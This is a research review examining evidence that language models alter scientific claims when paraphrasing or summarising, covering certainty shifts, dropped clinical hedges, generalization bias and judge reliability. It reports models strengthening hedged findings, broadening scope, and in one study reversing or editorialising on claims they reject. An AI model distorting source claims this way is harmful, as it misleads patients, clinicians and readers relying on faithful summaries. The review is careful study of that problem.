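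The validation supports using the judge in place of one average rater. It gives less support for trusting any single label, since 0.47 is far below 1.

Random errors by the judge also make distortion look more common and the bias look weaker. Suppose that, of the 100 rewrites above, 20 went up, 12 went down and 68 stayed the same. If the judge wrongly marks 14 of the 68 as changed, seven in each direction, the result is the earlier counts of 27, 19 and 54. The measured distortion is then 46% when the true figure is 32%, and the measured ratio of upward to downward changes is 1.4 when the true one is about 1.7.

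Some evidence suggests that the judge makes such errors. In an early test with three possible answers instead of five, it labelled 13 of 100 pairs as changed, 9 upward and 4 downward, although both sides of each pair were supposed to be equally certain. If the errors do lean upward, they would exaggerate the bias instead of hiding it. But 13 cases are too few to tell, and some may not be errors. When three of the researchers labelled pairs of this kind themselves, their agreement was only 0.22.

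### Checking each sentence against the source

A lower certainty score does not reveal whether the writer removed a booster, repeated a limitation from elsewhere in the source or invented a new doubt. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, developed a measure for the last of these. An ungrounded qualification is a restriction or doubt with no support in the material the writer was given. To find them, a model judge called DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads the source and then gives each sentence of the new text one of seven labels. Three of the labels count as ungrounded qualifications:

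- a statement that the results do not show something, or an instruction on how to interpret them
- a limitation, alternative explanation or missing check that the source does not mention
- a restriction to "the evaluated settings" or similar, without naming the settings

The other labels cover limitations that the source does mention, future work, ordinary claims and everything else. The rate is:

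ungrounded qualifications per 100 words = 100 × (sentences with one of the three labels) ÷ (total words)

The study used 77 paragraphs from computer science papers, with an average length of 128 words. One ungrounded qualification in a paragraph of that length gives a rate of 0.78 per 100 words. The original human-written paragraphs, scored in the same way to make the comparison fair, had a rate of 0.04. This is above zero because the first label applies even when a paper's authors wrote that their results do not show something.

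This rate detects only additions, so a rewrite that deletes every "may" in the source would score zero. Liao and colleagues therefore also have the judge list the claims in the original paragraph and record what happens to each one in the rewrite. The table applies their six statuses to a sentence about the invented drug study, "The drug lowers relapse."

| Status | Example of a rewrite |
|---|---|
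| Kept | The drug reduces relapse. |
| Strengthened | The drug clearly lowers relapse. |
| Weakened | The drug may lower relapse. |
| Scoped | In the patients studied, the drug lowered relapse. |
| Retracted | The study does not establish that the drug lowers relapse. |
| Dropped | (The rewrite does not mention the claim.) |

The softening rate is the share of the original claims that the rewrite weakens or narrows, and the retraction rate is the share that it retracts. Neither rate measures whether a change was a mistake. The invented study was observational, so the retraction is one of the most accurate sentences in the table.

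To test the sentence labels, the researchers had another model write 441 sentences of known types and inserted them into the authors' paragraphs. The judge caught 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations. Many of the inserted sentences used stock phrases such as "does not by itself establish", so the judge may do worse on subtler ones. A second model agreed with the judge on 97% of sentences in the rewrites, but that figure is inflated because most sentences contain no ungrounded qualification. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66.

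The retraction rate is less reliable. The judge's agreement with two other models on which claims a rewrite retracted was uneven, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.35. Two PhD students checked 58 claims from rewrites by one model, 46 of which the judge had marked as retracted. Both students saw a retraction in only 18 of the 58, and at least one saw a retraction in 28. The judge probably uses a looser definition of retraction than people do. But all the model judges agreed on which writer retracted the most claims, so the measure is better for ranking writers than for estimating how often they retract.

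### How often people exaggerate

Journalists and scientists were changing the strength of scientific claims long before language models were. Wührl and colleagues had people with degrees in the relevant fields rate 800 pairs, each with a finding from a paper and a sentence about it from a news story or tweet.

| Change from paper to report | Science news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% |
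| Correlation, or stated lack of a relation, becomes a cause | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% |

Expressed certainty changed in 60% of all pairs. It rose in about 33%, so it must have fallen in about 27%, which is only 1.2 rises for every fall. The most common change was one step on a four-point scale, from "somewhat certain" to "certain".

Belem and colleagues also applied their model judge to 397 pairs of human-written news from the collection that Wührl and colleagues had used, and found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of them. Only Wührl's sample includes tweets, but tweets and news had almost the same share of increases, so this is unlikely to explain the gap. A better explanation is that Wührl's raters judged the certainty of each sentence separately. The correlation between raters averaged 0.44, and with ratings that noisy, two equally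 certain sentences will often get different scores. A judge that sees both sentences can answer that there is no clear difference. Comparing the 60% for people with a figure for language models that came from the model judge would therefore be a mistake.

Pei and Jurgens matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with descriptions of the same findings in the news, and their classifier rated the news as less certain on average. One reason may be that journalists replace exact figures with words like "roughly", which counts as a loss of certainty even if the main claim is as strong as before. The classifier may also have missed increases in certainty, as related classifiers did in Belem's tests, although those tests did not cover the overall score that Pei and Jurgens used here. There is therefore less evidence than one might expect that journalists make findings sound more certain. The evidence that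 they make findings broader is stronger.

People other than journalists can also exaggerate a finding on its way to the public. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues studied whether exaggeration in health news was associated with exaggeration in academic press releases, and in 2020, Yu and colleagues compared the strength of causal claims in papers and press releases. A press release may already present a correlation as a cause before a journalist sees it, so comparing the news story with the paper cannot show who made the change. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2001 which found that scientists, too, often leave out the original hedges when they paraphrase other people's papers.

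### What each human baseline can establish

A human baseline is the human text or judgement with which researchers compare a model's wording. The most common baseline is the source text. Comparing a rewrite with its source shows whether the model changed the strength of a claim, but not whether a person would have done better. This comparison is the right test if the user asked for the same meaning in different words.

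To tell whether language models escalate findings more than people do, researchers need human texts of the same genre. The rate for human-written news is 23.9%, compared with 44% to 75% for language models on the same measure. But the journalists could use other information and had their own editorial aims, whereas the models had a single sentence and an instruction to rewrite it for a newspaper. Belem and colleagues also kept only news sentences whose content closely matched the paper, which probably makes the journalists look more faithful than they usually are. They call the comparison a check on the size of the effect, not a controlled experiment. Even a fair comparison would show only whether models are worse than journalists, and matching journalists may not be good enough for a doctor who needs to know what a paper found.

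Summaries by experts are a more demanding baseline. Comparing a specialist's summary of a paper with a model's, written for the same readers, shows whether the model departs from what a skilled person would write. A difference isn't necessarily an error by the model. The specialist may have toned down a claim because of later studies, or may share the field's habit of overstating a certain kind of result.

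Any comparison with people who know more than the model can count their well-founded qualifications as ungrounded. Liao and colleagues had models write paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results, and compared them with what the paper's authors had written about the same experiments. The authors' discussion paragraphs had 0.38 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, more than most of the models had, because the authors knew things about their work that were not on the sheet.

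Pooled ratings are a baseline for judgements rather than texts. They can show whether typical readers notice a difference between two sentences, which a word count cannot. Their relevance depends on who the raters were, so the average of 129 American graduates may be a poor guide to how radiologists read "consistent with". Pooled ratings also cannot show whether the data justify a claim, which requires a score based on the paper's evidence.

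Belem and colleagues found that models often change how certain a finding sounds, but did not measure how much more often models do this than people given the same task. An experiment could measure this by giving people and models the same findings and instructions, then having the same raters compare the results with the sources. Belem and colleagues leave this to future work.

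## The case that models make findings sound more certain

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments by Belem and colleagues, who gave language models one-sentence findings and asked them to reword each one without changing its content. The tasks didn't call for stronger claims, but most of the models strengthened findings more often than they weakened them.

### How often certainty changed

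The scientific material was 397 sentences from papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. Models either paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it as a New York Times journalist would. The medical material was 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. A classifier had rated half of these sentences as uncertain and half as certain. Models either paraphrased them or put them into plain language for a patient. The prompts were short, to resemble what ordinary users type, and none mentioned certainty.

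The judge described in the previous section, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its source. The table shows the share of rewrites that it rated more certain or less certain than the source.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
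| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The news figures are all well above the 23.9% for human-written news, though Belem and colleagues did not control that comparison.

Some of the changes were large. In one source sentence, a theory of how channels in cell membranes open and close "is also consistent with" certain genetic studies. Claude Haiku 4.5, writing as a journalist, called the theory a "discovery confirmed by genetic studies". GPT-5.4 nano wrote that the experiments "further support" the theory, which also strengthens the original claim, but by less.

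Other changes were probably hard to avoid. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings prohibited copying phrases from the text, so a model that followed it could not keep "these results suggest" and had to use a similar phrase. The prompt for paraphrasing radiology sentences had no such instruction, and the rates there were much lower. Belem and colleagues instead propose that models fall back on familiar wordings for general scientific claims because their training included many of them, but have no prior information about a particular patient's lungs. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two tasks differed in both prompt and material.

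### Which way it changed

In science, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowered it, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1.7 times as often and Qwen3 8B twice as often. In radiology, the ratios for these three models were between 1.5 and 1.9. GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty slightly less often than it lowered it in science, with a ratio of 0.9, but three times as often in radiology. Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty equally often in science, but in radiology it lowered certainty more often, with a ratio of 0.6.

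Hedged findings were the most likely to become stronger. Belem and colleagues looked at the 100 scientific findings that sounded least certain and the 100 that sounded most certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain findings, while the models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain. In radiology, models strengthened 25% to 30% of the uncertain sentences and generally weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Llama was again an exception and weakened certain sentences at least as often as it strengthened uncertain ones.

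Liao and colleagues point out that stronger wording is not always an overstatement. One paper concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the programme "significantly reduced" it. The trial may well have measured such a reduction, but the model's claim was a guess because it had only that one sentence to work from.

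Most of the changes were slight. But among the news rewrites that the judge rated "clearly" stronger or weaker, four of the five models still strengthened 1.4 to 1.8 times as many findings as they weakened.

Belem and colleagues also scored the rewrites with their retrained classifier, and the results give some independent support to the finding that models raise certainty more often than they lower it. The classifier had missed most increases in certainty in earlier tests, so it should understate this tendency. Averaged over the five models, it still rated 20% of the scientific paraphrases as more certain than their sources and only 10% as less certain. Its ratings for Llama differed from the judge's, with 11.8% of radiology paraphrases rated as more certain and 1.2% as less certain, so Llama may not be an exception in radiology.

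### Could length, genre or a ceiling explain it?

A model may drop hedges only because it is shortening a sentence, and shorter outputs did tend to sound more certain. But when Belem and colleagues adjusted for length and similarity of meaning, news rewriting still raised certainty more than paraphrasing did. Among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still strengthened about 45% to 55%, roughly the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite strengthened overall. Shortening therefore explains some of the added certainty, but probably only a small part of it in the news task.

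Genre is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Science journalists often write "researchers have discovered" where a paper says "these studies provide evidence", and a model asked to imitate a journalist will do the same. Belem and colleagues reply that the models changed certainty much more often than real journalists did, and that genre cannot explain changes in paraphrasing. But both points concern how often certainty changed, and the direction of the change depended heavily on the task. Averaged over the five models, 39.7% of news rewrites were more certain than the source and 24.6% were less certain, compared with 26.7% and 23.9% of paraphrases. The classifier did detect a clear tendency towards greater certainty in paraphrases, so the tendency is probably real there too, but the evidence for it is much stronger in news rewrites.

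The third objection is that heavily hedged sentences can hardly become less certain, so a sample with many of them would automatically shift toward greater certainty. Flat assertions have the opposite limit. Belem and colleagues answer that their lowest and highest certainty groups were the same size, so the two limits should have cancelled out.

That deals with the ceiling, but models might also rewrite everything in an average tone. This would strengthen hedged findings more often than it weakened confident ones, because the typical finding in the sample is fairly plain and the hedged ones are further from it than the confident ones are. The ranking assigns each finding a strength, and the ratio of two strengths gives roughly the odds that the judge would call one more certain than the other. Among the 15 examples printed in the paper, the median strength is 4.71 in the high group, 0.189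 in the middle and 0.0021 in the low group, so the high group is about 25 times as strong as the middle, and the middle is 90 times as strong as the low group.

This can't be the full explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already the most confident. Whatever the cause, the effect is the same for someone who reads a hedged finding restated with average confidence.

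### Larger models

The five models above are mostly small and cheap, so Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three of the families. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of news rewrites with changed certainty fell from 74.8% to 55.7% for Claude and from 75.3% to 69.5% for Gemini, but rose slightly for GPT, from 44.3% to 46.1%. The researchers correctly conclude that distortion persists in larger models, but its direction changed more than the totals did. In the table, the figures for "less certain" are the total minus the share that became more certain.

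| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
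| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The full GPT-5.4 weakened scientific findings twice as often as it strengthened them, even when writing as a journalist. This is the opposite of the pattern in the paper's title. Using a GPT model as the judge is unlikely to be the only cause, because the classifier also found that GPT-5.4 mini weakened more news findings than it strengthened (16.4% against 10.8%). Among the Claude models, the share of strengthened findings fell steadily as model size increased, and Opus 4.7 strengthened and weakened findings at similar rates. Among the larger models, only Gemini's still strengthened findings much more often than it weakened them.

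The models rank differently in the radiology results. GPT-5.4 strengthened almost six times as many sentences as it weakened, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened more than it strengthened. Whether a model tends to strengthen or weaken claims in one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to what it does in another.

Neither these experiments nor the other studies in this section tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The direction varied so much between models from the same company that it would be a mistake to assume the newest ones strengthen findings as Claude Haiku 4.5 does.

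### Repeated paraphrasing

If someone asks one chatbot to summarize a finding and another to polish the summary, the finding is rewritten twice. Belem and colleagues simulated a longer chain of rewrites by having each model paraphrase its own output until there were five versions, then compared each version with the original.

In science, most of the change came in the first pass, after which the shares of stronger and weaker findings both levelled off. One reason may be that the text stops changing. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated rephrasing sometimes settles into a small set of recurring sentences and sometimes keeps producing new ones, but it did not measure certainty.

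In radiology, the models strengthened more sentences with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of strengthened sentences grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first version and the fifth, while the share of weakened sentences hardly changed. One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions, the effusions "may be present" and finally "are present".

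Each step in that chain is small, and the last is the most serious. A model that sees only the previous version can't restore a hedge that an earlier pass removed, because the text no longer shows that the radiologist was unsure. Belem and colleagues also point out that the radiology sentences contained 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so there were more of them to lose. They don't claim that this explains the difference. Their sampling probably contributed to it, since they chose half of the radiology sentences for their uncertainty.

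### Whole abstracts and reports

Because people usually ask for a summary of a whole text, Belem and colleagues had the five original models rephrase each of 500 abstracts at about the same length or summarise it in a sentence. Journals had published the abstracts in 2020, before chatbots were common. The judge matched each claim in the abstract with its counterpart in the new text, then compared their certainty.

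The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims, far fewer than in the single-sentence tasks, but they increased it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they decreased it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio and strengthened 21% of the claims. With 800 full sets of radiology findings, the models changed certainty in only 2% to 5% of sentences, and the ratio of increases to decreases ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

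The ratios for abstracts are the most striking in the paper but among the least secure. GPT-5.4 nano strengthened about as many claims as it weakened on single scientific findings, but three times as many on abstracts. Models may lose more hedges when they compress a whole abstract, or the judge may tend to report increases in certainty when it has to find the matching claims itself. The researchers checked this method only on radiology reports, and they describe all the document results as initial evidence.

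### Support from other studies

The closest independent support comes from clinical text. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used a list of expressions such as "likely", "cannot exclude" and "no evidence of" to extract 9,184 statements about medical conditions from 1,200 hospital documents. Three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients. The researchers searched the output for each condition to see whether its level of certainty was preserved, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

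With ordinary prompts, the models mentioned only 33% to 55% of the conditions. Of those, they turned 38% to 45% into definite assertions and added hedging to only 1% to 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify the right level of certainty 78% of the time when asked directly, so misunderstanding hedges was not the main reason it failed to preserve them.

Du and colleagues' numbers are not comparable with those of Belem and colleagues, though they appear to show a much stronger shift towards certainty. About 35% of the statements Du and colleagues extracted were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", which contain no doubt to remove, so it is unclear what it means for a model to have made one of them definite. The rest all expressed some uncertainty. The benchmark has no category for firm positive findings, the statements a model could most easily soften. The study is good evidence that hedges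 often disappear from clinical summaries, but a much weaker test of whether models strengthen findings more than they weaken them.

*SciZoom* (2026) looked for signs of the same tendency in published papers on machine learning and language processing. After language models arrived, hedges such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in abstracts, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. The paper argues that a shift in research norms would also have increased assertive language, so the pattern fits models removing hedges.

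That argument seems weak, since researchers can drop hedges without boasting more. The change is also small in absolute terms, at about one lost hedge for every 12 abstracts of 200 words. Without knowing which authors used a language model, nobody can say that models caused the change.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of how models alter people's writing, supports only part of the case. It used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback and each student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model revised the same drafts using the same feedback. The researchers represented each essay's meaning as a list of numbers to measure how far each revision moved it. The students' revisions moved the essays a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions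 moved them further and in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, removed the hedge "perhaps" and added a condition about using the cars efficiently. The models also used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns in general revisions, which may mean that they cut phrases such as "I think". The study's main results show that models change meaning, but they don't count hedges or measure certainty, so they don't show that models make claims more certain.

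In their other experiment, they asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model took a neutral position 68.9% more often than essays by people without it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that models make findings sound more certain, because neutrality is different from hedging, and a writer can state firmly that the evidence is mixed. The participants also chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

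Claims that models reject provide a clearer counterexample. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made a conflicting claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the first kind faithfully but only 66.7% of the second. The tested models' failures included changing "confirmed" to "claims", adding a correction, refusing to summarise, and reporting the opposite of what the document said.

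These documents were artificial, and many of the claims were false or offensive, so the results don't show much about how often models weaken ordinary findings. Claude's failures on the safety-related documents were mostly refusals, which a reader would notice. Because Zahraei and colleagues had no category for a summary that strengthens its source, they could not have detected the problem that Belem and colleagues describe. But the study does show that a model that strengthens many findings can still weaken or reverse one it takes to be false.

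## The case that models make findings sound broader

A rewrite can keep every hedge in a finding and still overstate it by applying it to people or circumstances the researchers didn't study. Each row of this table contains a version of a finding from the invented drug study, and every version includes the word "suggest".

| Change | Sentence | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| None (source) | The results suggest that the drug lowered relapse in the 1,200 patients studied. | |
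| Past to present tense | The results suggest that the drug lowers relapse in these patients. | The effect is a standing fact, not only something that happened during the study |
| Patients studied to a generic | The results suggest that the drug lowers relapse. | The effect extends to patients at large |
| Description to recommendation | The results suggest that doctors should prescribe the drug to prevent relapse. | The benefit outweighs the side effects and the cost |

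Most of the evidence that models broaden findings in this way comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). One abstract in the paper's sample reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The summary added a hedge, but it also turned one trial's result into a general claim about coffee.

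### How often summaries broadened a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from four general medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and four multidisciplinary ones, such as *Nature*. For the abstracts, they used three prompts: a plain request for a summary, one with an instruction to work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

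Two researchers then classified each text's conclusions. They labeled a text "generalized" if at least one of its results was a generic statement, was in the present tense or recommended an action, and "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them, and agreement was good (kappas of 0.79 to 0.95). A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it was generalized and its source was restricted, whether or not the evidence justified the broader claim.

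The table shows the results for the six models that the researchers tested in March 2025 with the simple prompt on the 100 medical abstracts. Of these abstracts, 80 had restricted conclusions and 20 already had generalized ones.

| Model | Generalized summaries, out of 100 | Restricted abstracts broadened, out of 80 | Generalized abstracts narrowed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
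| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. The range covers all three prompts, and each figure is the number of generalized summaries minus the 20 abstracts that were already generalized. DeepSeek had 46 generalized summaries, which gives 26, and LLaMA had 93 with the third prompt, which gives 73. Only the other 80 abstracts had conclusions that could be broadened, so LLaMA broadened 91% of them.

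In the experiments on certainty, models often weakened findings as well as strengthening them, but when they changed a finding's scope, they mostly broadened it. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed three, partly because the sample had four times as many restricted abstracts as generalized ones. The percentages in the table account for this imbalance and still show a strong bias toward broadening in the top three models, much less in ChatGPT-4.5, and hardly any in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, 20 generalized abstracts are too few to estimate precisely how often a model narrows.

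Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models produced generalized conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did, and that no Claude model was among the six. This makes the models sound more different than they were. ChatGPT-4.5, which is among the six, produced 41 generalized summaries, only one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 is also above the 0.025 threshold for significance that the researchers set for this analysis. Claude models had the lowest rates overall, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries were still generalized twice as often as the abstracts, and a larger sample might well have made that difference significant.

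Newer models tended to do worse. With the same abstracts and prompt, the number of generalized summaries rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o, and from 19 for Claude 2 to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. These comparisons are imperfect because the older figures come from a programming interface and the newer ones from the companies' websites, where undisclosed settings may affect the output. The LLaMA comparison avoids this problem because the researchers used a programming interface for both models, and it shows the largest increase, from 51 for LLaMA 2 70B to 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

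### Newer models and the missing replication

Newer models have since replaced all ten, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on 2026 models. The closest thing to a replication is an informal check that Grawitch describes in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay criticising the study. He ran the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and a single article can't show much about either model.

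*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of clinical trial records. Annotators scored six problems, the worst of which was claims with no basis in the record, and the three models had broadly similar results. An unsupported claim can be a wrong number or an invented detail, so the study doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 broadens findings. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, a research project on how people and models reshape findings, reports that model summaries often removed hedges and strengthened causal claims, but these changes are also different from broadening a finding's scope.

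Quoting the 2025 rates as facts about current chatbots would therefore be unsafe. The study's trend from older to newer models gives some reason for concern, but ChatGPT-4.5 did not follow it.

### The comparison with specialists

Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries of 100 articles on clinical studies from NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists summarise new research for other doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly more likely to be generalized than those of the articles. The models' conclusions were significantly more likely to be generalized than the articles', and their odds of being generalized were 4.85 times those of the specialists' conclusions (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

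The paper describes this odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated it as "five times more likely". But an odds ratio compares odds, which here are the number of generalized summaries divided by the number of restricted ones. If 40 of 100 specialist summaries were generalized, the odds would be 40/60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to about 76 generalized summaries in 100, a large difference from 40 but less than twice as many.

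The ratio also pools very different models. Four of the six sets of model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from DeepSeek. Separate odds ratios, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, range from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, used through its API, to about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, so it can't show whether the models with the lowest rates on abstracts would have matched the specialists.

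### Mostly a matter of tense

A summary could count as generalized for any of three reasons, but the main count seems to have depended on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. This makes sense because they define generics as present-tense statements, and recommendations are normally in the present tense too.

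Many of these summaries also replaced a claim about particular patients with a generic one, the most common change the researchers found. Models added recommendations much less often. The older models did so in at most 10 of 200 summaries, and they removed recommendations about as often. The evidence that models turn descriptions into advice is therefore weak, at least for those models.

The importance of the main result then depends on how readers interpret the difference between "lowered" and "lowers".

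### How people and models read generics

No fixed share of cases makes a generic true. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* that people accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Yet undergraduates in earlier studies took new generics to cover almost every member of the category. A scientist who writes "The drug lowers relapse" may mean that relapse was lower on average, but a patient may conclude that the drug will work for her.

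*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models interpret scientific conclusions. The researchers took 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and biomedicine and wrote each as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They collected ratings from 192 laypeople (people with at most an undergraduate degree) and 240 people with higher degrees, plus 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Raters used five-point scales to judge how widely each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was.

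| Ratings of generics, compared with laypeople's | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists who use generics may therefore lead the public to read their findings more broadly than they intend. Peters and colleagues worry that models make this worse, because a model that treats generics as broad and credible may write summaries that the original scientists would reject.

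The worry is reasonable, but high ratings are weak evidence for it. A model may rate "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" highly because it has learned a lot about statins, which do reduce them. Peters and colleagues note that DeepSeek often cited established knowledge to justify its ratings. Abassy and colleagues similarly tested twelve models on generics, many of them everyday ones such as "Ducks lay eggs", and found that acceptance depended mainly on whether the models judged the statement to be true.

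The ratings also don't predict which wording a model chooses. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") in 52% of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose it in 4%, even though it had rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 had. Among the people who gave an answer, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the generic. ChatGPT-5's choice is more direct evidence than its ratings because the question was about how to report a finding.

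Tense mattered less to laypeople than to psychologists. Averaged over all raters, including the models, past-tense conclusions were rated 0.36 points less broad than generics. The reported coefficients imply a drop of roughly a quarter of a point for laypeople, 0.7 for psychologists and close to zero for the two models. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" would therefore mislead a psychologist more than a member of the public, who already reads the past tense quite broadly. If models treat the two forms as equally broad, that may also help explain why they make the change so freely.

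The hedges "might" and "the study suggests" had a similar effect, lowering the ratings by 0.30 points even though the rest of the sentence was still a generic. Keeping "suggests" in a broadened summary therefore probably makes readers apply the finding less widely, but it doesn't tell them which patients the researchers studied.

### Is the abstract too narrow a standard?

Grawitch objects that the 2025 study compared models' summaries with two deliberately narrow kinds of text. Authors write abstracts to be brief and easy to defend, and Journal Watch is written for clinicians. He argues that people expect a summary to include some interpretation, closer to the Discussion section of a paper, where authors routinely generalize beyond their data. If the abstract is the standard, any broader phrasing counts as an error, whether it is an exaggeration or a reasonable inference.

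A count of overgeneralizations gives minor and serious ones the same weight. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed "was" to "is" but kept the population and the comparison. Another abstract reported that young people with type 2 diabetes who took dulaglutide weekly, at one of two doses, had better blood sugar control over 26 weeks than those on a placebo. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo. Each summary counts as one overgeneralization, although the LLaMA summary could mislead a doctor far more.

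Peters and Chin-Yee found that models drew broader conclusions than their sources, but they state that they did not assess whether those conclusions were warranted. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, a stronger claim than the study supports.

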